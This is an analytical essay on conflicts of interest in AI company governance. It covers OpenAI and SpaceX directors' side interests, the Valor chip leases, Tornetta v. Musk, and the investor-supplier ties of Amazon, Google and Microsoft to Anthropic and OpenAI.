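At the trial, Musk's side argued that such incentives had led Brockman to support Altman, who drove OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, and had potentially compromised Brockman's independence. The timing helps this argument, since Brockman, Musk and other leaders were discussing a for-profit structure in the same year. When a board member privately pays a charity's staff with his own money, he also weakens the board, because it can't judge what they earn or whom they feel they owe.

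Asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." The emails also help his side, because Altman told Musk's own adviser about the stake. He was therefore not hiding it from Musk, who was still on the board and could have raised it there. Whether the other directors knew is unclear. OpenAI has publicly responded to the lawsuit by saying that Musk is bitter about its success and wants to help xAI. That may be true, but Musk's motives have no bearing on how the gift affected Brockman's.

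The weakest step in Musk's argument is the link from the gift to the for-profit plan. Brockman agreed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, about 3,000 times what the family-office interest was worth in 2017. That stake gave him a far larger reason than the gift to want a company with shares, whatever he felt about Altman. The gift matters more to whether Brockman could judge Altman as a director. He chaired the board in November 2023, when four other directors dismissed Altman without telling Brockman beforehand, and he resigned the same day. His resignation fits Birchall's prediction, but he may also have acted out of conviction. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave too, and there is no sign that they had a share of Altman's family office.

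Brockman also disclosed shares in Helion and in Cerebras, which he held at various points when OpenAI was discussing buying Cerebras. He owns roughly 3.5% of OpenAI, so he would gain from an overpayment to Cerebras only if he owned a larger share of Cerebras than that. But his holdings weaken Altman's recusals, because Brockman, as president, is a natural person to take over a decision when Altman steps out, and he had shares in the same two suppliers.

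### The chip leases from a SpaceX director's firm

Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board, founded and runs the private equity firm Valor Equity Partners. He first invested in SpaceX in 2008 and that year lent Elon Musk, who had run out of money, $1 million, according to NDTV's *Antonio Gracias* (2026). Valor now leases computing equipment to xAI, mainly the graphics chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

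SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the payments due on three leases. The dates come from Roytburg's *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (2026).

| Lease | Signed | Total payments | xAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025 | $6,986 million | Separate company controlled by Musk |
| Second | January 2026 | $6,633 million | Separate company controlled by Musk |
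| Third | April 2026 | $6,587 million | Part of SpaceX |
| All three | | $20,206 million | |

SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. They came to $885 million in 2025 and, The Irish Times reported, $857 million in the first two months of 2026. By the end of April, the 2026 total had reached $1,917 million.

The first lease is a sale-leaseback, in which an xAI subsidiary sold chips to Valor for cash and rented them back. If the buyer takes control of the equipment, the chips leave the seller's books and the rent is an ordinary expense. If the seller keeps control, accountants treat the cash as a loan secured by the chips and call the arrangement a "failed" sale-leaseback. SpaceX classed the first lease this way and recorded $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025, along with $66 million of interest. According to Roytburg, the debt to Valor was about $9 billion by the time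 SpaceX filed to go public.

Roytburg wrote that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, had refused to treat the deals as normal leases and forced the debt onto the balance sheet. This is an inference, and the audit report gives it little support. PwC approved the accounts, which are management's responsibility, and added a paragraph drawing attention to significant transactions with related parties. It singled out only revenue from long contracts as especially hard to judge. The term "failed" also refers to who controls the chips, so it doesn't show whether a sale-leaseback was a good deal for the company.

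The accounts allow a rough estimate of what Valor charges. If the 2025 payments first covered the interest and then reduced the debt, Valor advanced about $5.3 billion on the first lease and will collect about $7 billion. The $1.7 billion difference must cover Valor's own costs and its investors' profit. Whether that is too much depends on how long the lease runs, what the chips will be worth at the end, and what other lenders were asking. xAI was a weak borrower, paying 12.5% on some of its secured notes, so Valor's terms may have been generous.

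Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that companies usually promise that their terms with insiders are "no less favorable" than terms with outsiders. SpaceX makes that promise about its agreements with Tesla but not about the Valor leases. "They know how to say it when they want to say it," Willens said. He added that if the lease terms are too generous, the payments could work as a disguised dividend to Gracias.

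Willens's inference is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX also leaves the promise out of its description of xAI's battery purchases from Tesla. SpaceX's lawyers may simply have vouched for contracts SpaceX signed itself and declined to vouch for those it inherited with xAI. This would not explain the third lease, which xAI signed after the merger. Either way, shareholders lack the promise for most of the money.

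#### Who would gain from an overpayment of $100 million

Valor holds 503 million SpaceX shares, which amount to 4.0% of the company, or 3.8% after the public offering, and less than 1% of the votes. On 20 May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ally Gracias Stands to Make Billions Off SpaceX IPO* (2026) put the stake at 7.3%, and a day later Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) called it a 4% economic stake. The 7.3% figure is Valor's share of the 6.9 billion Class A shares, the kind SpaceX sold to the public. The 4% figure is its share of all the stock, including 5.6 billion Class B shares, which have the same claim on profits but carry ten votes each and nearly all belong to Musk.

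The right figure for Valor's financial stake in SpaceX is 4%. If SpaceX overpays Valor by $100 million, Valor's side collects $100 million and loses $4 million through its SpaceX shares, a net gain of $96 million. Using 7.3% by mistake would give $92.7 million, so the error barely changes the incentive to overcharge. It has a much larger effect on the value of the holding, which is $68 billion at the offering price of $135 a share. Taking 7.3% of the whole company would almost double that value.

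Gracias would get only part of the $96 million, because outside investors own much of what Valor's funds hold. If he were entitled to a fifth of both the lease profits and the SpaceX shares, he would gain $20 million and lose $800,000. He would lose money on an overpayment only if his share of the lease profits were less than a twenty-fifth of his share of the SpaceX holding.

The best argument that no overpayment happened is that Musk would bear $40 million or more of the loss, since he has between 40% and 50% of SpaceX's shares, depending on whether one counts those he has yet to earn. He also doesn't need to buy Gracias's vote, because he controls about 85% of the votes himself. Musk attributes his friend's fortune to "absolute support, even when it looked like SpaceX would fail". Investors who backed SpaceX in 2008 did take a risk, and the value of those shares doesn't suggest a favour.

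Musk's shareholding protects the other shareholders from a careless price, but it gives them no way to check the price themselves. SpaceX did not disclose whether Gracias recused himself from approving any of the leases, an omission that both Willens and Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, found notable. SpaceX's board may not have had to approve the first two, because xAI was still a separate company. It did have to decide on the guarantee and on the February 2026 merger, in which SpaceX took over a company that owed billions to a SpaceX director's firm. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy on related-party deals, with review by its audit committee, only when it went public, after all three leases were signed.

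Minow, who has four decades of experience in the field, called the arrangement the worst she had seen. It is also among the largest. Public investors helped pay for it. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the offering's proceeds in advance, and some of that money went to repay debt held by Valor.

*SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed a much larger lease with outside lenders in October 2026, which made a better test possible. If SpaceX published the cost of both leases, investors could compare them. SpaceX was by then a stronger borrower than xAI had been a year earlier, so a somewhat lower rate on the new deal would prove little, but a rate half as high would be harder to explain.

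Gracias is also joining SpaceX's compensation and nominating committee, according to Roytburg. He has no direct stake in what SpaceX pays Musk. A Delaware court has already considered how reliable his judgement is on Musk's pay.

### *Tornetta v. Musk*

Delaware judges have long been reluctant to infer disloyalty from friendship. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), about the company of the television host Martha Stewart, the Delaware Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circles as the chief executive did not by itself make a director dependent on her. The same court gave more weight to shared property in *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), where it found reason to doubt the independence of a director who co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder of Zynga, a games company. The judges, who were deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, reasoned that people rarely buy a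 plane together unless they are very close. The same reasoning would have made it hard to dismiss a $10 million interest in a colleague's family office, had such a case come before them.

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options on 1% of the company's shares for each of 12 sets of targets, a package worth up to $55.8 billion. He held 21.9% of Tesla at the time, according to Quimbee's *Tornetta v. Musk*. Most of the shareholders without a personal interest approved the package. Shareholder Richard Tornetta sued Musk and his fellow directors. Gracias is among the defendants in the judgment's caption, reproduced in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024).

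The business judgment rule would ordinarily have protected the award, but Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery examined who had negotiated it for Tesla. The chair of the compensation committee had known Musk for 15 years. Directors had made their fortunes from investments in his private companies, gone on holiday with him, and used the connection to raise money for their own businesses, according to LexBlog. Gracias testified that he had made between $900 million and $1 billion from Tesla by 2021. Asked whether the association had built generational wealth, he replied, "We have amassed a great deal of wealth, yes." He had been Tesla's lead independent director for eight years, a label based on stock-exchange tests that mostly concern a director's ties to the company itself.

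McCormick found that these ties left the directors beholden to Musk, and that he had controlled this transaction even though he owned far less than half of Tesla. That finding shifted the burden of proof to the defendants, who had to show that the process and the price were entirely fair, as JD Supra explains. In January 2024 she ruled that they had not. She called the process "deeply flawed", according to TRT World's *Elon Musk wins appeal to reclaim $56 billion Tesla pay package*, and cancelled the award.

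Tesla's shareholders approved the package again in June 2024, but McCormick refused to change her ruling, partly because she found that Tesla had misled them about the vote. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award, whose options were by then worth more than $100 billion. It held that a court may undo a deal only if it can return everyone to where they started, and that nobody could give Musk back six years of work or take the gains back from shareholders. It awarded Tornetta's side $1 in damages and cut the lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law At An Inflection Point*.

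The justices could have reversed McCormick on whether Musk controlled the deal or on whether the second vote cured it. They chose the narrower question of the remedy because they had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in Morris James, 2026). Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission Of Musk Pay* notes that they did not rule on whether Musk was a controller or on the board's process. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) therefore describes McCormick's conclusions on his control as intact. However, the higher court did not endorse them, and the phrase "varying views" suggests that at least one justice would have overturned them.

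Later plaintiffs will find her reasoning harder to use. In 2025, while the appeal was pending, Delaware's legislature amended section 144. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board now counts as a controller only with at least a third of the votes and real managerial power. Musk's 21.9% would not have been enough. *Tornetta* remains a careful judicial account of how wealth, friendship and shared investments can stop a board from bargaining, but it is a poor precedent for recovering money. Musk clearly controls SpaceX because he holds a majority of its votes, and SpaceX is a Texas company rather than a Delaware one.

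### What studies of socially tied boards have found

McCormick was judging one board, but economists have looked for the same effect across hundreds, mostly through much milder ties. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in America by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. They looked for things directors shared with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. By the conventional test, which counts only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. When Hwang and Kim also required social independence, the figure fell to 62%. Chief executives whose boards passed both tests earned less, and their pay and jobs depended more on the company's performance.

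This is only a correlation, since a powerful chief executive may both get a high salary and fill the board with friends, without the friends causing the high salary. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate studied the S&P 1500, a list of large, medium and small listed American companies, and found that powerful chief executives do appoint more directors with ties to them. To separate the effect of those ties from the chief executive's power, they compared how company value changed when connected and unconnected directors died or retired, because those departures weren't arranged to change the board's ties. The chief executive's choice of friends is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. Ties to the chief executive lowered company value, especially where few other controls existed, and companies with more such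 ties made more acquisitions that destroyed value. The company still picks each replacement, but this is much stronger evidence than a simple comparison.

Friendly boards have advantages too, because people tell friends about their problems earlier. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, Breno Schmidt (2015) found that investors reacted better to takeovers by companies whose boards had social ties to the chief executive when he was likely to need advice, and worse when the board's main job was to restrain him. An AI company needs both advice and restraint from its board, but on a contract with the chief executive's own supplier it needs restraint.

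These results probably understate the problem at SpaceX, since a shared university is a much weaker tie than a billion dollars earned by backing the same man. They are a less certain guide to Anthropic, where two of the directors, Daniela Amodei and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are sister and brother, a tie that no measure of shared background captures. Most of their wealth presumably comes from the same company's shares, so dismissing him would not necessarily cost her money, and *W* would consist mainly of her family life and her job as president, where she works under him. The trust's directors hold four of the seven seats, so they can outvote both siblings.

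### Directors with AI businesses of their own

Some directors have ties to the company's products rather than to its chief executive. Bret Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023. He also co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells AI agents that handle customer service for other companies. Sierra is a customer of OpenAI because it builds on OpenAI's models, among others, and a rival because OpenAI sells businesses tools for making similar agents. Investors valued Sierra at $10 billion in September 2025. If Taylor owned a quarter of Sierra, an OpenAI decision that changed Sierra's value by 1% would change the value of his stake by $25 million.

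Taylor has said that he steps out of OpenAI discussions that overlap with Sierra. That deals with votes on a competing product or a special discount, but it works less well for general matters, such as OpenAI's model prices and release dates, which affect Sierra along with thousands of other customers. A chair who left the room for all of those would miss much of the board's work. He also can't forget what he has read in board papers when he plans Sierra's products, though nobody has shown that he misused any of that information.

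Two newer OpenAI directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks that are OpenAI customers, Nubank in Brazil and BNY in the United States. Their conflict is weaker because a cheaper chatbot hardly changes a bank's value.

Adam D'Angelo's conflict drew more suspicion. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and runs the question-and-answer site Quora, whose app Poe lets users choose among chatbots from OpenAI and other developers. In October 2023 Poe began paying people who built popular bots on it. On 6 November OpenAI announced that users could build custom versions of ChatGPT and would later be able to earn money from them in a store. Eleven days later D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed Altman, and commentators suggested that D'Angelo had acted to protect Poe.

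D'Angelo did not publicly answer this at the time, and the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the evidence supports D'Angelo. Three other directors voted the same way, and none of them had a business that competed with the store. Poe depended on OpenAI's models, so chaos at OpenAI was unlikely to help it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. D'Angelo was also the only one of the four to keep his seat when Altman returned, which Altman is unlikely to have accepted if he believed the story about Poe. Still, the announcement gave D'Angelo a reason to resent OpenAI's management just before he judged it, and he would have been easier to defend if he had left either the board or the chatbot business earlier that year.

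Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because his venture firm, Greylock, was investing in start-ups that used OpenAI's models, and he wanted to avoid conflicts on both sides. The board lost one of its most experienced members eight months before it dismissed Altman.

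## Investors that are also suppliers, customers and rivals

Reid Hoffman dealt with his conflict of interest by leaving OpenAI's board, and Bret Taylor deals with his by recusing himself. Conflicts involving an investor with no one on the board have to be handled differently. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but it has neither a director nor an observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, and its shares carry no votes. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, and develops competing models called Nova. Google is in much the same position with its Gemini models.

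The figures below for Amazon and Google come mainly from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, which uses the final prospectus. Most of the others come from the October version of the prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

| Company | Money put into Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay it | Competing interest |
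|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Nova models |
| Google | About $33 billion, with more conditional | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Part of up to $15 billion planned with Nvidia, plus shares bought at the listing | $44.9 billion | Own models, large stake in OpenAI |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit, plus shares bought at the listing | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Builds chips for OpenAI |
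| SpaceX | – | Up to $120.5 billion | Grok models |

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. But it is unusual for a company to say that it may be unable to manage a conflict with its own suppliers.

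The arithmetic of Ruth's cooling firm applies here too. If Anthropic overpays Amazon by $100 for computing, Amazon collects the whole $100 and loses $14.60 through its 14.6% of Anthropic's shares, which leaves it $85.40 ahead. Amazon does have one reason not to overcharge, because the stock market may value a dollar of Anthropic's yearly profit more highly than a dollar of Amazon's. But overcharging would lose Amazon money overall only if the market valued Anthropic's profit more than about seven times as highly. That is conceivable, since Anthropic listed at about 200 times its latest quarterly operating profit, annualized, but most of that price reflects expected growth.

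### Where an invested dollar goes

If Amazon buys one dollar of new Anthropic shares, its cash falls by a dollar and its investments rise by a dollar, so it records no expense. When Anthropic spends that dollar renting Amazon's chips, Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue. If the chips, electricity and staff cost Amazon 65 cents, it reports 35 cents of profit. Amazon now owns a dollar's worth of shares at a net cost of 65 cents, and its cloud business appears to have grown.

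Anthropic uses the computing time to run Claude for a business that pays, for example, $2 for it through Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, Amazon would keep 32 cents and pass $1.68 to Anthropic, which would use some of it to pay its next cloud bill.

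Critics call such arrangements *circular financing*. Whether they are a problem depends on whether businesses want Claude and pay for it with their own money. If they do, Amazon has financed a good customer in Anthropic, as a bank might. If nobody buys, Amazon's extra revenue lasts only as long as it keeps investing, and its shareholders may mistake its own spending for demand. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent start-up phone companies the money to buy their products. When those companies collapsed, the makers lost both the loans and the sales.

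Anthropic's accounts are fairly reassuring about the past. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, so customers were covering the cloud bills. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most of the money it raised had therefore not yet gone back to investors as payment for computing.

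Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five computing deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Unless revenue grows by more than half, Anthropic will have to pay some of the bills with money invested by its suppliers and others.

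Amazon's stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, also brought it $62.9 billion in reported paper gains between January and September 2026, Lichtenberg notes. A rise in Anthropic's valuation therefore directly increases the reported profits of the companies that help fund it.

### Money that arrives in stages

Investors rarely hand over a large sum at once. They pay part of it at the start and the rest when the company reaches agreed milestones, which limits their losses if the business fails. This also makes it harder for the company to change its plans, because a board that abandons the milestones gives up the remaining money it was counting on.

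OpenAI accepted a condition of this kind that affected its governance. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit arm by the end of the year. The nonprofit's directors were still negotiating that restructuring with two state attorneys general. SoftBank had no vote on the restructuring and the directors remained free to refuse it, but refusing could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

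Google's funding for Anthropic depends partly on revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, while Hindustan Times reported in late October that $20 billion tied to performance targets was still to come. Both figures could be right if Google had already paid $10 billion. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so shareholders cannot tell how hard they would be for Anthropic to reach.

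A company can miss a revenue target by being careful. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The article suggests that these customers probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. Cutting them off is the right thing to do, but it moves the company further from its targets. Nobody has produced evidence that Google's terms have influenced a decision of this kind, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic may have met the targets easily.

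Amazon will release up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, NDTV Profit reports, so the contract rewards Anthropic for expanding the kind of spending that earns Amazon money. In their first deal, in 2023, Amazon paid $1.25 billion immediately, and either side could trigger the other $2.75 billion, according to Denar.mk's *„Amazon“ инвестира 4 милијарди долари во конкурентот на „OpenAI“ и „ChatGPT*. Amazon could not threaten to withhold the second payment, because Anthropic could trigger it itself. But Anthropic had to promise to rely primarily on Amazon's cloud and to train future models on Amazon's chips.

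Threats to withhold money were more serious in 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at a little over $4 billion. A $5 billion installment is less than 4% of the cash and investments Anthropic held in June 2026, so it could afford to lose one. It now depends on these investors mostly for computing power and sales.

#### Amazon's 12% cap

Amazon also owns convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for Anthropic shares. It may convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%. Without the cap, converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg.

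The limit does little to protect Anthropic because Amazon can waive it, though Amazon chose not to for the listing. Amazon's 14.6% holding is already above 12%, probably because the cap is calculated on a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. The limit may be more useful to Amazon, which can keep its visible stake modest while holding a claim on much more. Even fully converted, the shares would normally have no votes, so the cap affects Amazon's share of the profits but hardly affects its influence.

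### Chip makers that finance their customers

Broadcom turns Google's designs for AI chips, called TPUs, into chips that factories can make. In March 2026 it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, from Anthropic in place of cash for quarterly equipment rent. The contract, as quoted by Rijo, provides that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash".

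The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic also does not pay in cash. The interest is added to the debt each quarter and compounds. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest, which would turn the same $1 billion into $1.90 billion.

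The 9% rate doesn't look bad for Anthropic. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt, which is repaid only after other creditors are paid, was trading at around 8.5% in the autumn. Broadcom also takes a real risk by accepting notes for its equipment, since it would be left with them if Anthropic failed. But the arrangement limits Anthropic's choice of chips. Anthropic could spend a $42 billion bank loan on the best chips available, whereas it can use the Broadcom notes only to pay Broadcom's rent, so it would have to find new money to switch to another chip maker.

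Similar arrangements link several companies. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Anthropic can spend Nvidia's money on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft can then spend it on more Nvidia chips. In September 2025 Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's equipment. AMD did the reverse and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, around a tenth of the company, for a cent each, in stages linked to OpenAI's chip purchases and AMD's share price. This gives OpenAI a discount on AMD's chips but adds a cost to each purchase from AMD's competitors.

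When Anthropic went public, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale at $83 a share, the same price the public paid. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't sell them shares cheaply in return for better supplies, but it cannot show whether Anthropic pays a fair price for those supplies.

### Control of computing power

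Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google their minimum sums "regardless of actual usage". It must pay Amazon for any shortfall in its promised spending, and it can cancel that contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Anthropic also says that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, since engineers tune training software to a particular kind of chip. Even if its board decided that Amazon was a poor partner, the company would have to keep paying Amazon until 2036.

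A supplier can also put pressure on a customer without breaking any promise. Anthropic has told investors that demand for Claude consistently exceeds its computing power. When chips are scarce, cloud companies decide whose equipment to install first, and Anthropic warns that they may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so if equipment came a few months late, the company could keep its customers supplied by taking capacity away from research. That would delay its next model, which might benefit a supplier with a competing model.

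This gives Anthropic good reason not to annoy its suppliers, for example by publicly criticising Gemini's safety or supporting a law that the cloud companies oppose. Anthropic has not reported any such threat from a supplier, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a punishment from an ordinary delivery delay.

SpaceX, one of these suppliers, is also a rival because it owns the maker of Grok. Its prospectus recorded an agreement to sell Anthropic capacity in two groups of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By October the possible total had reached $120.5 billion. Either side could leave the original deal with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

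The exit clause is more flexible than Amazon's terms, but it lets a rival withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power in three months. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so replacing what it lost could take a year longer than the notice period. If the enlarged deal has the same clause, Anthropic cannot easily do anything that would make Elon Musk want to invoke the clause.

Musk has his own reasons to keep the deal. At the original price, Anthropic's payments over sixteen months would cover everything xAI agreed to pay Valor on its three chip leases. But he also has to decide whether a data centre serves Claude or Grok, and Anthropic has no part in that. SpaceX's shareholders might prefer the rent, while the engineers building Grok might prefer the chips.

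### Selling through a competitor's shop

Sales through cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google accounted for 47%, or $2.16 billion, in 2025 and kept roughly $351 million in fees. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026 and 44% over the first nine months, which implies that it fell to about 40% in the third quarter. This is the first sign that Anthropic's reliance on cloud providers may be easing.

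The fees have probably risen much faster than the sales. Payments to channel partners, a group that includes the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion. If all of the increase went to the clouds, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales, more than twice the 2025 rate of 16 cents. Other partners must have received some of the money, but the clouds' rate would have stayed at 16 cents only if those partners received more than half of it.

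The cloud providers also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and they collect payments on its behalf. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Investors in private companies usually have contractual *information rights*, such as the right to regular accounts and forecasts. Amazon and Google would know a great deal about Anthropic's business even without them. When Google's salespeople offer Gemini to a company that buys Claude through Google's cloud, Google knows, or could find out, what that company pays, so Anthropic cannot easily hide a price cut meant to undercut Google.

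Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage, telling investors that the cloud providers' sales networks let it reach customers at a scale that no single organisation could easily copy. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and sales through the cloud providers grew faster still, which supports this claim. But Anthropic gets two-fifths of its revenue through three providers and would find it painful to leave any of them, even if it discovered that one was steering buyers towards its own product.

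### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI relied on a single large backer for much longer than Anthropic did. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. In return, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a licence to its technology and a share of its revenue.

Under its exclusive agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI could not rent computing power from anyone else, even when Microsoft had too little. In January 2025 the companies replaced this exclusivity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI could use another provider for new capacity only if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI signed large contracts with other providers in this period, so the right mostly delayed its use of them rather than preventing it.

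The licence affected decisions unrelated to computing. OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed in July 2025, reportedly in part because Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology. Even if a board approves such a purchase, it can fall through if the seller doesn't want an investor's contract to apply to its product.

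Microsoft also had a *consent right* in practice, meaning that some changes needed its agreement. OpenAI's restructuring would turn Microsoft's claim on future profits into shares, and OpenAI could not rewrite that contract alone. The negotiations took about a year. As SoftBank's deadline approached, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement more urgently, which improved Microsoft's bargaining position.

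#### The observer seat

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote, and has no duty of loyalty to the company, only a contractual duty of confidentiality. This matters most when the directors discuss the observer's employer. OpenAI's board could hardly plan a move to another cloud provider, or decide the most it would pay Microsoft, with Microsoft's observer present. Companies often ask observers to leave for such items, but the observers still learn from the agenda that the board is discussing something confidential.

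Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft's limited role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the US and Europe were then examining the partnership, which may better explain the decision. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would instead hold regular meetings with important partners and investors. Microsoft therefore probably lost little information, but OpenAI gained more, since its directors could again talk without Microsoft present.

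#### The October 2025 recapitalisation

The restructuring gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake then worth around $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights ended once OpenAI achieved this, so before the panel was agreed, OpenAI's board had a financial reason to declare it early.

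OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud less than a week later. The speed suggests that the old right had been holding OpenAI back, although it had not prevented earlier deals. Microsoft gave up control over what OpenAI could do in exchange for a large, ordinary financial interest in its success. The $250 billion commitment restored some of the old dependence, because OpenAI can buy elsewhere but must still pay Microsoft.

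### What the competition authorities found

Officials in two countries have had access to confidential contracts while studying these partnerships. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

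According to the staff, the cloud companies had obtained large financial interests and revenue-sharing rights, along with varying rights to consultation, exclusivity and control over certain decisions. The contracts required the AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The cloud companies also received sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not get. The staff warned that the partnerships could raise the cost of switching to another cloud and make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and skilled engineers.

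The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. All five commissioners voted to publish it, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to the section on possible harms, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman within days. The report's description of the contracts is therefore stronger evidence than its predictions. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about. She was repeating an earlier view, but the sums had grown enormously since.

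The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a more specific conclusion about Microsoft in March 2025. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor has *material influence* if it can affect a company's commercial policy, *de facto control* if it determines that policy in practice, and a controlling interest if it holds most of the votes. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger, which the CMA may review.

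The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019. After considering Microsoft's role in Altman's reinstatement and OpenAI's recently declining reliance on Microsoft's computing power, it concluded that Microsoft had not since gained de facto control. The only increase in control had happened in 2019, too long ago for the law's review period of a few months, so the CMA closed the case. It said the decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

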